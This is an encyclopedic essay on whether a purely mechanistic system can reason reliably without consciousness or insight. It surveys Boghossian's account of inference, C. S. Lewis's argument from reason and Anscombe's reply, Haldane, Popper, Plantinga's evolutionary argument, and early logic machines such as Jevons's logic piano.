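# Whether a Purely Mechanistic System Can Reason Reliably Without Consciousness or Insight into Logical Relations

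## The question and the terms it depends on

Philosophers disagree about whether a purely mechanistic system, such as a computer, can reason reliably if it has no experiences and never sees that one claim follows from another. The dispute spans epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and the philosophy of mind. It concerns people as well as computers, because on many views a human brain is also a mechanistic system. Some hold that reasoning deserves trust only if the reasoner sees that the conclusion follows, and that nothing made up entirely of physical causes could see this. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, used this argument against the view that nature is all there is. Others hold that a process deserves trust if it regularly leads from true premises to true conclusions, whether or not anyone understands or feels anything in the process.

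In an example from Paul Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012), a woman wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so she concludes that the streets are wet. The example illustrates a very ordinary kind of reasoning, which is quick and undemanding but still conscious and voluntary. A man with the same two beliefs might think "it rained last night" and then have the thought "the streets are wet" simply pop into his head. A computer program might store the two premises as sentences, with a rule to add Q whenever its memory contains both P and "if P, then Q", and so add "the streets are wet". All three start from the same premises and reach the same conclusion. The dispute is about what, if anything, the woman has that the man and the program lack.

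The story about the man doesn't say what led him from one thought to the other. Years of damp mornings may have linked the two thoughts so that one now brings up the other, which psychologists call association. Or his mind may have combined both premises outside his awareness, so that he noticed only the conclusion. In *Inferential Transitions*, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum propose a way to distinguish association from unconscious inference. Someone who infers that a thing is yellow because it is a banana will normally stop if they learn that bananas are really red and the yellow ones were a prank. An association weakens only when one thought repeatedly occurs without the other, so learning this would not weaken it.

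The program can also be built in more than one way. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a system hard-wired to add that the streets are wet whenever it registers rain, with no general rule behind the step. Given "it snowed" and "if it snowed, the roofs are white", this system adds nothing. The program with the rule about P and Q adds "the roofs are white", because its rule applies to the form of the sentences, whatever their subject.

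### Good arguments and reliable processes

An argument is a set of claims, one of them the conclusion and the rest premises. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) describes an inference as a movement of thought in which the thinker starts with some beliefs and then forms a new one, gives one up, or comes to hold one more or less firmly. Philosophers disagree about what else a movement of thought needs to be an inference.

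An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. In the rain argument, if the streets are dry, then either it did not rain, and the first premise is false, or it rained and the streets stayed dry, and the second premise is false. The premises cannot both be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is valid and its premises *entail* its conclusion. The argument is valid whatever the weather, even after a dry night, when its first premise is false.

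Evidential support is weaker. "It rained last night", taken alone, makes it more probable that the streets are wet, but a warm wind may have dried them by morning. Most reasoning outside mathematics and logic relies on this kind of support. In everyday speech, people say a conclusion "follows" in both cases.

A truth-preserving rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The program's rule, which logicians call *modus ponens*, is truth-preserving. Reversing it gives a rule that can fail, because it would infer "it rained" from "the streets are wet" and "if it rained, the streets are wet", even if the water came from a burst main.

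Reliability is a looser standard, and it applies to processes instead of rules. A reliable process yields mostly true conclusions across the circumstances of its use, given true inputs. The routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" is not truth-preserving, because it fails in a shopping street with a glass roof, but it may still be highly reliable in an ordinary town. A claim of reliability therefore needs to specify a range of circumstances, since a process can be reliable in one range and useless in another. If the woman mistook the noise of a neighbour's sprinkler for rain, her false conclusion doesn't count against the reliability of the process, because the input was false.

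A belief is justified when someone holds it on good enough grounds or in a good enough way. Philosophers have long disagreed about which of these matters. On one view, the believer must have good grounds, and perhaps must also be able to tell that they are good. On another, reliabilism, it is enough that a reliable process produced the belief.

Having good grounds for a belief also differs from using them. Suppose the woman knows both premises but believes that the streets are wet only because her horoscope promised a damp day. She has a good reason for her belief but does not hold it for that reason. Philosophers call the missing relation *basing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. One belief can help to cause another without being the reason for it. In an example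 of Alvin Plantinga's, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, believes that he sees her, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for it. The cause has to work in the right way, and philosophers have not agreed on what that way is. The same difficulty arises for machines, because the program's stored premises cause the new sentence to appear, but that alone does not settle whether they are the program's reasons for anything.

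### Mechanistic systems

In a mechanistic system, physical causes or fixed computational steps fully explain every change. Logicians use "mechanical" more narrowly, to describe methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is mechanical if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces its result in a finite number of steps, can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, and "demands no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from that person. The program's rule meets all these conditions. A person who carries out a mechanical method may still have insight, as the woman would if she applied the rule by rote and also saw why it works.

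A language model is mechanistic in the broad sense but does not resemble that program. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that a computer uses to calculate how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next in a given text. To write, the computer picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on enormous amounts of text adjusts the numbers to improve these predictions, and further training often adjusts them to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. A programmer who writes *modus ponens* into a program can point to the line that contains it. Nobody writes such a line into a language model, so if something in the model does the same job, researchers have to find it by experiment.

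### Insight and consciousness

Rational insight is seeing directly that one claim follows from another or gains support from it. If the woman has it, she sees that the premises could not both be true while the streets were dry, rather than merely having three thoughts in a row.

The word "consciousness" has at least two meanings, which the philosopher Ned Block (1995) separated in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when hearing rain on a roof. In Block's definition, which Daniel Stoljar quotes in *In Praise of Poise*, a state is access conscious if its content is "poised for use as a premise in reasoning" and for the rational control of action and speech. The woman's belief that it rained is access conscious because she can draw conclusions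 from it, use it to decide what to wear and mention it to a neighbour.

Block illustrates the distinction with blindsight, a condition that can follow damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision. An experimenter shows a vertical line in the blind part of a patient's visual field and asks what the patient saw, and the patient answers "Nothing". Yet some patients answer correctly time after time when pressed to guess whether the line is vertical or horizontal. Information about the line affects the guess, but the patient reports no experience of the line and cannot use the information freely in thinking or acting. Block points out that both kinds of consciousness are missing here, so the case cannot show by itself that experience makes information usable.

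Access consciousness seems to be the kind a machine could most easily have, but it helps little in deciding whether a machine reasons, because it is defined partly in terms of reasoning. The sentence "it rained last night" is available to the program's rule and to its printer. Whether it is available for reasoning depends on whether applying the rule is reasoning, which is the original question.

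Insight also differs from experience. The man whose thought just popped up is awake and having experiences, and he may even feel great conviction when the thought arrives. But on the simplest version of his story, he doesn't grasp why the streets must be wet. It is harder to say whether something with no experience at all could have insight. Philosophers often discuss such questions using a *zombie*, an imagined being that is physically or functionally identical to a person but has no experience. The woman's zombie twin would reach for her boots and say "the streets must be wet" in the same tone of voice, without experiencing anything.

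### Three questions that come apart

With these terms in place, the original puzzle divides into three questions about any system:

1. **Reliability:** are its conclusions reliably true, given true inputs?
2. **Inference:** does the system itself infer, or do its states merely follow one another?
3. **Rationality:** is the system rational in reaching its conclusions, and does it know them to be true?

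Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A moisture sensor that lights a lamp whenever the road is wet is highly reliable, but few people would say that it infers anything. A man who sees wet streets and reasons that, since rain wets streets, it must have rained is making an inference on almost any account, but he will be wrong whenever a street-cleaning lorry wet them instead.

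Boghossian gives a mathematical case that separates reliability from rationality more sharply. The Peano axioms are a few basic principles about the whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In Boghossian's case, someone goes straight from the axioms to the theorem, with no steps in between and no knowledge of Andrew Wiles's proof. This step is truth-preserving, meaning that it can never lead from a truth to a falsehood. Yet he holds that the person would not be justified in taking it, and he doubts that an ordinary person could make it as an inference at all. He regards the case as a puzzle for many reliabilist views.

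Keeping the questions separate affects what counts as evidence for each. A machine's record of correct proofs is direct evidence about its reliability, but concluding that the machine infers or knows requires a further premise about what inferring or knowing takes. Similarly, an argument that a machine understands nothing does not change its record of correct answers.

Writers also use the word "inference" for different things. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a volume edited by Anders Nes with Timothy Chan finds two conceptions among the contributors. Some take inference to be a process, conscious or not, that turns one set of represented claims into a logically related set. Others take it to be something a conscious subject accomplishes by understanding how premises and conclusion are related. Boghossian openly chooses the notion that matters when people assess one another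 as good or bad reasoners, and he sets machines aside because nobody holds a machine responsible for its reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want a notion that psychologists can test. Using separate words would remove some of their disagreement, but not all of it, because both sides also claim to describe what happens in a case like the woman's.

### Two choices that sort the positions

Most positions on what reasoning requires follow from the answers to two questions. The first is whether reasoning requires insight, or at least some grasp that the premises support the conclusion. The second is whether it requires phenomenal consciousness.

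Under Boghossian's "taking condition", a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. She can be wrong about the support, so taking it to exist does not amount to insight. He adds that in good reasoning, this taking rests on an intuition that the conclusion really does follow. He limits his account to reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily.

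In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Declan Smithies argues that a thinker can infer without representing any relation of support, and that a single inference can occur unconsciously. But in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, he holds that a being with no experience at all has no beliefs and cannot reason, because a state counts as a belief only if its content can appear in conscious judgment.

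Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that inference requires neither consciousness nor insight into logical relations. For them, a transition between thoughts is an inference if it happens because of their logical form, under a rule built into the mind's architecture. They do not address whether the resulting belief is justified.

| | Consciousness required | Consciousness not required |
|---|---|---|
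| **Grasp of support required** | Boghossian | Pettit comes close |
| **Grasp of support not required** | Smithies | Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum |

Fewer views clearly fit the remaining corner of the table. Boghossian quotes a proposal by Philip Pettit, who holds that a simple robot does not reason, because it cannot ask itself whether one proposition is consistent with another and let the answer guide what it believes. As stated, this requirement does not include experience, so a more sophisticated machine might meet it while feeling nothing. Other positions fall between the rows. Nicholas Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, argues that the reasoner needs an "epistemic feeling", a sense of how the thinking is going, rather than a belief about support or the bare transition alone.

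A philosopher can also make different choices for the three questions. For example, one could agree with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum that the program's kind of transition is inference, but agree with Smithies that a program without experience does not know that the streets are wet.

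## The argument that physical causes cannot yield trustworthy reasoning

The best-known argument that a purely mechanistic system cannot reason comes from *Miracles*, which C. S. Lewis published in 1947 and revised in 1960. Lewis argued that anyone who accepts naturalism undermines the reasoning that led to it. By naturalism he meant the view that nature is all there is and that a complete account of nature would explain every event, including every thought. Philosophers now call this the argument from reason. Some versions are meant to show that physical processes could not lead reliably to truth, and others that they could not amount to rational inference.

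### Lewis's first version and Anscombe's objections

The 1947 version rests on a rule, quoted in Smilde's *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles* (2011), that a thought cannot be valid if irrational causes fully account for it. Lewis illustrated the rule with two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. In one, he has often seen the dog muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. In the other, the dog is black, and he has feared black dogs since one bit him in childhood. The second explanation discredits his belief, although fear may be just as powerful a cause as evidence.

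Lewis then applied the rule to all thought. The philosopher Victor Reppert, the argument's leading recent defender, lays out the steps in *The Argument from Reason and Lewis's Post-Anscombe Revision* (2006). If naturalism is true, irrational causes can explain every belief, so no thought is valid, including the thought that naturalism is true.

Elizabeth Anscombe, then a young philosopher at Oxford, criticised the argument before the university's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948, with Lewis present. According to Smilde, she agreed with Lewis that naturalism was untenable but thought his argument against it was faulty. She had three main objections.

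Anscombe's first objection was that Lewis had confused irrational causes with nonrational ones. Irrational causes include passion, self-interest and stubborn loyalty to a party, which people distrust because they know such causes tend to produce unreasonable beliefs. The firing of a neuron is nonrational, because it is neither good nor bad reasoning. Learning that neurons caused a belief gives no reason to doubt it, unless that particular kind of cause is known to produce unreasonable beliefs. Antony Flew later compared this with morality, in a passage quoted in *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013), pointing out that atoms are neither moral nor immoral.

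Anscombe's second objection concerned the word "valid". People can explain the difference between valid and invalid arguments. She asked what more Lewis could mean by the word, and what in naturalism would prevent anyone from giving that explanation. The argument "It rained, and rain wets the streets, so the streets are wet" is valid whatever causes someone to state it.

Anscombe's third objection was that "why", "because" and "explanation" have several senses. Lewis wrote as if a full explanation of one kind left no room for any other. But three explanations of why a drink can is on a bookshelf may all be true: Reppert put it there, he wanted it recycled, and it is not a sphere that would roll off. Anscombe concluded that if a man has good reasons and they are genuinely his, then "his thought is rational, whatever causal statements we make about him".

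Reppert finds this puzzling and replies in *Anscombe's concession to Lewis* (2007) that calling reasons genuinely someone's own is already a claim about what produces and sustains the belief. The woman who relied on her horoscope had good reasons available but did not use them. If the difference between her and an ordinary reasoner is causal, a defender of naturalism still has to explain how reasons can be causes.

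Eric Mascall, another defender of Lewis, objected that nobody can assess an argument from outside the causal order. He imagined a man who hates a bishop and argues that because some churchmen are alcoholics and the bishop is a churchman, the bishop is an alcoholic. When a logician points out the fallacy, the man replies that people reject such arguments only because of something in their genes. Mascall is right that checking an argument takes further thought, which also has causes. But someone with an immaterial soul would also have to use reasoning to check reasoning, so this circularity is not unique to naturalism.

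### The revised argument

Lewis conceded the first two points in a note printed with Anscombe's paper. "Valid" had been a bad word, he wrote, and "veridical", meaning truth-telling, would have been better. For the 1960 edition he kept the chapter's first six paragraphs and replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones. By Smilde's count the original chapter used "irrational" twelve times and the new one never does. Lewis also changed its title from "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" to *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*. The revised argument can be set out in five steps:

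1. No belief is rationally inferred if nonrational causes can fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, nonrational causes can fully explain every belief.
3. So if naturalism is true, no belief is rationally inferred.
4. Nobody has good reason to accept naturalism without rationally inferring it from evidence.
5. So if naturalism is true, nobody has good reason to accept it.

Lewis thought the second premise followed from what naturalism means. Some self-described naturalists would reject it because they think complex brains have causal powers that physics does not describe. But most of the dispute is over the first premise.

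Lewis begins his case by distinguishing two senses of "because", a distinction Anscombe had pressed on him. "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday" gives a cause. "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground, since staying in bed is a reason to think he is ill but did not make him ill. A train of thought needs both relations at once, since the conclusion would never occur to anyone without a cause and would be true only by a fluke without a ground.

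Lewis argues that a thought cannot cause another simply by being a ground for it, because people constantly fail to draw conclusions that follow from what they think. Nobody who thinks "this is glass" infers everything that this implies. He concludes that one thought causes another in the right way only when the thinker sees that it is a ground for the other. Lewis says this rational insight must depend solely on the truth that the thinker sees. He compares it with hearing. If a bad cold fully explains the ringing in someone's ears, that person is not hearing a bell.

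The comparison does not quite support the premise, because real hearing also has a full causal explanation: a bell shakes the air, the air moves the eardrum, and nerves carry the signal to the brain. The explanation that cites the cold rules out hearing because it leaves out the bell, not because it is complete. Similarly, a complete physical explanation of an inference would rule out insight only if it left out the ground. Lewis's defenders can answer that the fact that one claim follows from another, unlike a bell, is not a physical object that acts at a particular time. It is therefore much less clear how a physical explanation could include it.

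Lewis also considered how naturalists might account for insight. Natural selection can improve a creature's responses, but he held that no such improvement turns a response into knowledge. People learned what light is through experiments and inferences, and could never have learned it from better eyesight alone. Experience can train people to expect fire where they see smoke, but Lewis thought reasoning begins only when they ask how the two are connected. A naturalist who argues that human thinking must reach truth because it is useful is relying on another inference of the kind in question.

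Smilde thinks the revision put less emphasis on the threat that reason might not work and more on what could explain why it works. That is an improvement, since nobody in the debate doubts that people sometimes reason well. Anscombe herself thought the new chapter was better, and wrote in 1981 that it showed more recognition of the depth of the problem. But she thought Lewis had not explored his own idea of an act of knowing that depends only on what is known, and that nobody yet had an answer to his question about how the grounds for a belief are connected with the belief actually occurring.

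### Haldane's change of mind

In both editions Lewis quoted J. B. S. Haldane, a biologist and outspoken atheist who had made a similar argument twenty years earlier. Haldane (1927), in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*, reasoned that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he had no reason to think his beliefs true, and hence no reason to think his brain was made of atoms. His beliefs might "be sound chemically, but that does not make them sound logically". In 1932 he wrote more bluntly that if his opinions result from chemical processes in his brain, the laws of chemistry, not logic, determine them.

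By 1940 Haldane was a materialist. In *Why I am a Materialist* he recalls wondering what guarantee he had that his thoughts were logical if they depended on chemistry. He says that books by Friedrich Engels and V. I. Lenin, helped by fifteen years of scientific progress, resolved his difficulties. From Lenin he took the view that matter is whatever exists independently of our knowing it, so the physics of the day describes it only provisionally. He also suggested that rhythms in the brain might copy certain features of objects, which would let a mind mirror the world accurately up to a point.

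This abandons the 1927 conclusion without identifying the mistake in the argument. A brain might mirror the rain and the streets accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, and Haldane doesn't explain why it would draw the right one. He also doesn't mention computing machines, and he denies believing that he is a machine, so the essay still differs substantially from the reply he eventually gave.

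That reply came in a short 1954 article, "I Repent an Error". *Haldane vs. Haldane* (Reppert, 2023) quotes Benjamin Fain, who summarizes it as the claim that computers obey the laws of physics and yet act in full accordance with the laws of logic, and that the brain may be like them. The reply is effective against the 1932 wording, which rested on the assumption that if chemistry determines an opinion, logic cannot. When a computer applies *modus ponens*, every change in its circuits has a physical cause, yet its conclusions follow from its premises because the circuits respond to the form of the sentences. The example does not show that brains work this way. It shows only that a physical process can agree with logic, whereas Lewis was asking for a thinker who sees that a conclusion follows.

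### Popper's questions about the computer

The philosopher of science Karl Popper accepted the computer as a counterexample to Haldane's argument and tried to repair the argument. His revision appears in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, a section of *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. The section traces the argument back to Epicurus, who complained that someone who says everything happens of necessity cannot criticise a person who denies it, since by his own account the denial also happens of necessity.

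Most of the section is a dialogue between a physicalist, who holds that only physical things exist, and an interactionist, who holds that abstract things, such as theories and standards of logic, also exist and affect the physical world. The interactionist begins by asking who designed the computer. Human minds built it to obey logic, using a great deal of logical theory. William Hasker, another defender of the argument from reason, makes the same point in a passage that Reppert (1998) quotes in *The Argument from Reason*. Hasker compares a computer to a television set, which passes on news that people gathered. He says the computer's rationality likewise comes from the people who design and use it.

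A machine that people designed to follow logic does not show that anything could come to follow logic in a world that began without minds. The physicalist in the dialogue replies that natural selection, experience and schooling have shaped human brains somewhat as a designer shapes a computer. Although he defends naturalism, Szalai (2024) accepts the objection about design in *Causes and Reasons* and considers the appeal to computers unnecessary. If the designers are wholly physical, so is the machine's whole history, but whether they are is the question in dispute. Still, Haldane's claim was about what physical causes rule out, and who built the machine makes no difference to that. Designers also do not always put the logic in by hand, since training determines the steps a language model takes.

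The interactionist also argues that since computers and brains both make mistakes, there must be some standard by which they are wrong, and asks what it is. The physicalist first suggests other computers, but those can fail too, and then logic books, but those can contain errors. When he suggests the principles that nearly all logicians accept, the interactionist asks whether logicians accept them because they are valid or they are valid because logicians accept them. Finally, the physicalist suggests that a valid inference is a useful one. But a valid inference can lead from a rich and useful theory to "1 = 1", which is true but useless.

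Popper adds that two physically very different computers can both work according to logic, while two that are almost physically identical can differ in whether they do. He concludes that the standards of logic are not physical. Materialism may be true, he says, but materialists have no right to claim that rational argument supports it, because in their view its standards are an illusion.

Popper is right that no particular machine, brain or book could be the standard of validity. He defines a valid inference as one with no counterexample, where a counterexample is an inference of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. The rain argument meets this definition, and a fault in a computer would not change that.

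It doesn't follow that something nonphysical has to act on a machine for it to meet the standard. Tables of oak and of steel can both be square, and a tiny difference in one leg can make a table wobble, but neither fact suggests that squareness or steadiness has a nonphysical cause. Popper's evidence that logical standards affect the physical world is that useful computers all conform to logic but need not be physically alike. This shows that "works according to logic" is a good way to classify computers, but physical causes alone could still have made them work that way.

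Popper's argument is a problem for materialists who say that nothing abstract exists. A mechanist need only claim that physical causes or fixed steps explain every change in the system, and can consistently add that seven is prime and *modus ponens* is valid regardless of what happens in anyone's brain.

When a calculator gives a wrong sum, we can call it a mistake because the calculator's maker intended it to add. If nobody made the system, it is harder to say what it was supposed to do, and so whether it made a mistake. Saul Kripke and James Ross developed this problem into arguments about meaning.

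### Whether the logical relation does any work

Hasker and Reppert ask why a thought occurs, not just whether it agrees with logic. Robert Koons, in his lecture outline *Lewis on Naturalism*, finds this idea in Lewis's revised chapter. On his reading, what people infer is generally reasonable only if having or lacking good grounds makes a causal difference to it.

According to Reppert, the materialist holds that physical causes operate without purpose, that nothing outside the physical world causes anything within it, and that the physical facts settle all the others. But he argues that in rational inference, accepting one proposition must help cause a person to accept another because of their content, and the person's grasp of a logical law must also play a part. If the state of the woman's brain at one moment, together with the laws of physics, is enough to produce its state at the next,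 then her belief that the streets are wet would have formed anyway, and the fact that it follows from her premises seems to contribute nothing.

Hasker imagines a world physically identical to this one but without the laws that connect brain states with mental states. Everyone there would move and speak exactly as people do here, but without any thoughts. Hasker concludes that if nothing outside the physical world can affect it, mental facts make no difference to what happens. The argument depends on such a world being possible. Physicalists who believe that thoughts are brain states deny that it is, because a world with the same brain states would then have the same thoughts.

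Reppert agrees with Anscombe that one event can have several explanations, but he thinks they can fit together in two ways. A physicist could explain why a peg goes into a hole without using the words "peg" or "round", but the roundness is still there in the arrangement of the particles. Being money, by contrast, is a matter of human convention. So is the fame of a baseball from a celebrated game, which raises the ball's price but does not help it break a window. Reppert considers the logic of computers conventional too. Since conventions depend on minds, he argues, computers cannot show how a physical mind could reason.

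This seems right about what a computer's symbols mean, if their meaning depends on the people who use them, but wrong about their form. The program that applies *modus ponens* responds when one string of symbols appears both alone and after "if". The presence of this pattern is a physical fact about the machine's memory, and changing the pattern changes what the machine does next, so by Reppert's own test it is like the roundness of the peg.

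The more general problem here is the exclusion problem, which philosophers associate with Jaegwon Kim. If a physical event already has a sufficient physical cause, any separate mental cause seems redundant, except in odd cases where an event has two sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same instant. Brandon Rickabaugh and Todd Buras (2017), whose argument Szalai reports, apply this problem to reasoning. They hold that a belief with a complete mechanistic explanation cannot also have a rational one. In their view, the same thought could occur in different brain states, so the particular brain state does the causing and the content of the thought adds nothing. On this view, the brain would have reached the same conclusion from different premises, or from none.

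That last step does not follow. If the physical facts determine what a person thinks, then a person who had thought of different premises would have been in a different brain state, which could well have led to a different conclusion. Szalai similarly points out that the physical explanation would differ if someone had reached the same conclusion from other premises.

Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has been trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too, so "because it was red" is the better explanation. In the same way, "because she believed that it had rained" may explain the woman's conclusion better than a list of the neurons that fired, since she would have concluded the same if a few of them had fired differently. On this view, the content of the belief does not compete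 with the brain state, just as red does not compete with scarlet.

Even if this is correct, it gives a causal role to the content of her premises, and the defender of Lewis may want one for the logical relation itself. Van Dyk (2020), in *Microphysicalism and Rationality*, judges many of Hasker's and Reppert's arguments incomplete or mistaken, but defends one based on this demand. He argues that an inference justifies a belief only if the logical relation between the propositions can help to cause the inference. He recognises that the main objection is whether this makes sense, and answers that a conscious agent who grasps the relation makes it effective non-mechanically. But this does not explain how the agent's grasp alters what happens in the brain.

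An experimenter also cannot test for such an influence directly. The rain premises entail their conclusion in every possible situation, so nobody could remove the entailment and see whether the woman still draws the conclusion. But an experimenter can change what the premises are about. When they are about snow instead of rain, the program with a general rule still draws the corresponding conclusion, and the system hard-wired for rain does not. Both are equally mechanical, but only the program is sensitive to the form that makes the argument valid.

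Fred Dretske offers a way to include the logical relation in the causal explanation. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Pressing a button triggers a doorbell, but the electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why that button rings a bell instead of opening the garage. Similarly, a programmer may have put *modus ponens* into a program because it never leads from truth to falsehood, and a child's learning may strengthen patterns of thought that turn out to give true results. In such cases, the mechanism exists and works as it does partly because the pattern preserves truth.

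This does not remove the exclusion problem entirely. Dretske's account explains why rain thoughts lead to wet-street thoughts in the woman, but once the wiring is in place, its history adds nothing to what her present brain state causes. An exact copy of her, formed by chance a moment ago, would take the same step without having learned anything. This hardly matters if the question is whether her conclusions are reliably true. But Lewis was asking for something that she herself does when she draws the conclusion, and it is doubtful that a history she may know nothing about could supply it.

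### Plantinga's evolutionary argument

In an argument he developed from the early 1990s, Alvin Plantinga asks how likely it is that human faculties are reliable (R), given naturalism (N) and the theory that they evolved (E). He writes this probability as P(R | N & E) and argues that it is either low or impossible to estimate. He thinks that someone who accepts naturalism and evolution and sees this has a reason to doubt everything those faculties produce, including the belief in naturalism. He also thinks God could have guided evolution to produce creatures capable of knowing the truth, so he does not conclude that evolution is false.

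Natural selection favours adaptive behaviour, which Plantinga argues does not require true beliefs. If the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour, as the exclusion problem suggests, selection cannot act on that content. If it does have an effect, false beliefs can still produce useful behaviour when combined with the right desires. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man named Paul who wants to be eaten by a tiger. Whenever he meets one, he decides that it is unlikely to eat him and runs off to look for a better prospect. He survives because his false belief and strange desire together make him run away.

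In later work Plantinga gave a numerical example. Suppose a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, and that it counts as reliable only if at least three quarters of them are true. The probability that it is reliable equals the probability of at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, which is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions are open to question. Beliefs are not independent like coin tosses, because a few faculties produce many of them. If a single faculty produced all 1,000 beliefs and was equally likely to get all of them right or all of them wrong, each belief would still have an even chance of being true, but the probability that the faculty was reliable would be one half. So the tiny figure comes mostly from the assumption of independence.

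Many naturalists also reject the even odds. On theories like Dretske's, what a mental state represents depends partly on what it normally indicates and what it leads the creature to do. If tigers regularly cause a certain state in Paul, and the state makes him run, that is good evidence that the state represents danger. An interpreter would need a special reason to conclude that he wants to be eaten. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober add that selection can act only on variants that exist. To show that false beliefs were just as likely to evolve, one would have to show that ways of thinking that produced them were available to our ancestors and worked as well.

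These replies are strongest for beliefs about tigers, food and other people. Evolution gives much less reason to trust unaided opinions about reality as a whole, such as naturalism. Naturalists can point out that science does not depend on unaided opinion, since people test their ideas with instruments, calculations and one another's criticism. Plantinga answers that this testing uses the very faculties in doubt. But a believer who argues that God made those faculties trustworthy is using them too, so a doubt this general would undermine both sides.

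Even if Plantinga were right, his conclusion would not extend to every mechanistic system. His argument about the reliability of human faculties depends on how those faculties came about, and a computer has a different history. People can also check a computer's answers against results they have reached in other ways.

### Unreliable or not rational

In his revised chapter, Lewis links reliability and rationality by saying that a conclusion without a ground would be worthless and could be true only by a fluke. The two are separate in a computer that applies *modus ponens*. Its conclusions have grounds in the sense that they follow from its premises, and since the program takes only steps of that kind, it is no fluke that they are true whenever the premises are, even though the computer may have no insight into why they follow. The lack of insight therefore gives no reason to expect false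 conclusions, and an argument that mechanism makes reasoning unreliable needs a further premise, such as Plantinga's claim about evolution.

The claim about rationality is harder to dismiss. *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* defends Lewis by saying that beliefs with nonrational causes would be unjustified even if true. A computer's record of true conclusions does not refute this. If a rational inference has to happen because the thinker sees that the conclusion follows, a naturalist has to explain what that seeing is and how a physical process could include it. Lewis argues that no such explanation is possible. His comparison with hearing does not establish this, and the exclusion problem establishes it only if the seeing is separate from what happens in the brain.

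Whether naturalism defeats itself also depends on what counts as a good reason. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, so they can reject Lewis's first premise, or accept it as a definition of "rationally inferred" and reject the fourth. On their view, scientists whose methods reliably lead to truth could have good reason to believe in naturalism even if physical causes fully explain how they came to believe it.

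## How a machine can obey logic without understanding it

The idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation was three centuries old when Haldane changed his mind about computers. Thomas Hobbes set it out in 1651 in *Leviathan*, where the chapter *Of Reason, and Science* defines reason as "nothing but Reckoning", the adding and subtracting of names. Two names make a statement, two statements make a syllogism (an argument with two premises), and many syllogisms make a demonstration. Hobbes wrote that the final conclusion can be no more certain than the statements it rests on. He compared someone who neglects this to a householder who adds up the totals of his bills without checking how the sellers reached them.

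In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas*, published in 1684, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz pointed out that people often reason without thinking about what their symbols mean. Someone who thinks about a polygon with a thousand equal sides doesn't consider what a side is, or equality, or a thousand. The words stand in for those thoughts. Leibniz called this "blind or symbolic thinking" and found it in algebra, in arithmetic and almost everywhere else. He warned that symbols can hide a contradiction. "The fastest motion" sounds meaningful but is impossible, because if a wheel turned with that motion, a spoke extending beyond the rim would move faster still. As a safeguard, he recommended arguments whose conclusions follow from their form, as they do in a correct calculation. Leibniz's blind thinker still knows, or believes he knows, what the words mean and could explain them if necessary,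 but a machine that worked in the same way might have no such understanding.

### From the logic piano to the Logic Theorist

The English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons had such a machine built in the late 1860s. It drew on George Boole's method of writing syllogisms as equations and Charles Babbage's design for an engine to carry out calculations. *Logical Piano Lessons* (Dunning, 2022) describes the machine as a box with 21 keys like those of a small piano. The user enters premises about four classes, A, B, C and D, and rods and pulleys leave on display only the combinations that the premises allow.

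Suppose B stands for beasts, C for carnivores and D for dogs, and a lowercase letter means that something is not in that class. With a fourth letter, A, which this example doesn't use, there are sixteen combinations, from ABCD to abcd. "All dogs are carnivores" removes the four that contain D and c. "All carnivores are beasts" removes the four that contain C and b. In the eight that remain, D never appears without B, so all dogs are beasts.

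Jevons wrote that mind seemed able to create "its own rival in the wheels and levers of an insensible machine" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *William Stanley Jevons as polymath*, 2026). The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce was less impressed. In *Logical Machines* (1887), he worked through a syllogism of the same form and complained that finding the conclusion in the display was harder than drawing it unaided. The machine removed combinations, but a person still had to notice what the remaining ones had in common.

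Peirce nevertheless thought that all reasoning machines rely on a simple principle, which is that the builder has to create a relation between parts of the machine that behaves like the relation the argument depends on. If event A in the machine always brings about event B, and B always brings about C, then A always brings about C, even though nobody built a separate link between A and C. Amini, in *Logical machines*, explains that Peirce used such devices to argue against psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are laws of human psychology. Jevons's piano produced correct results without having any psychology.

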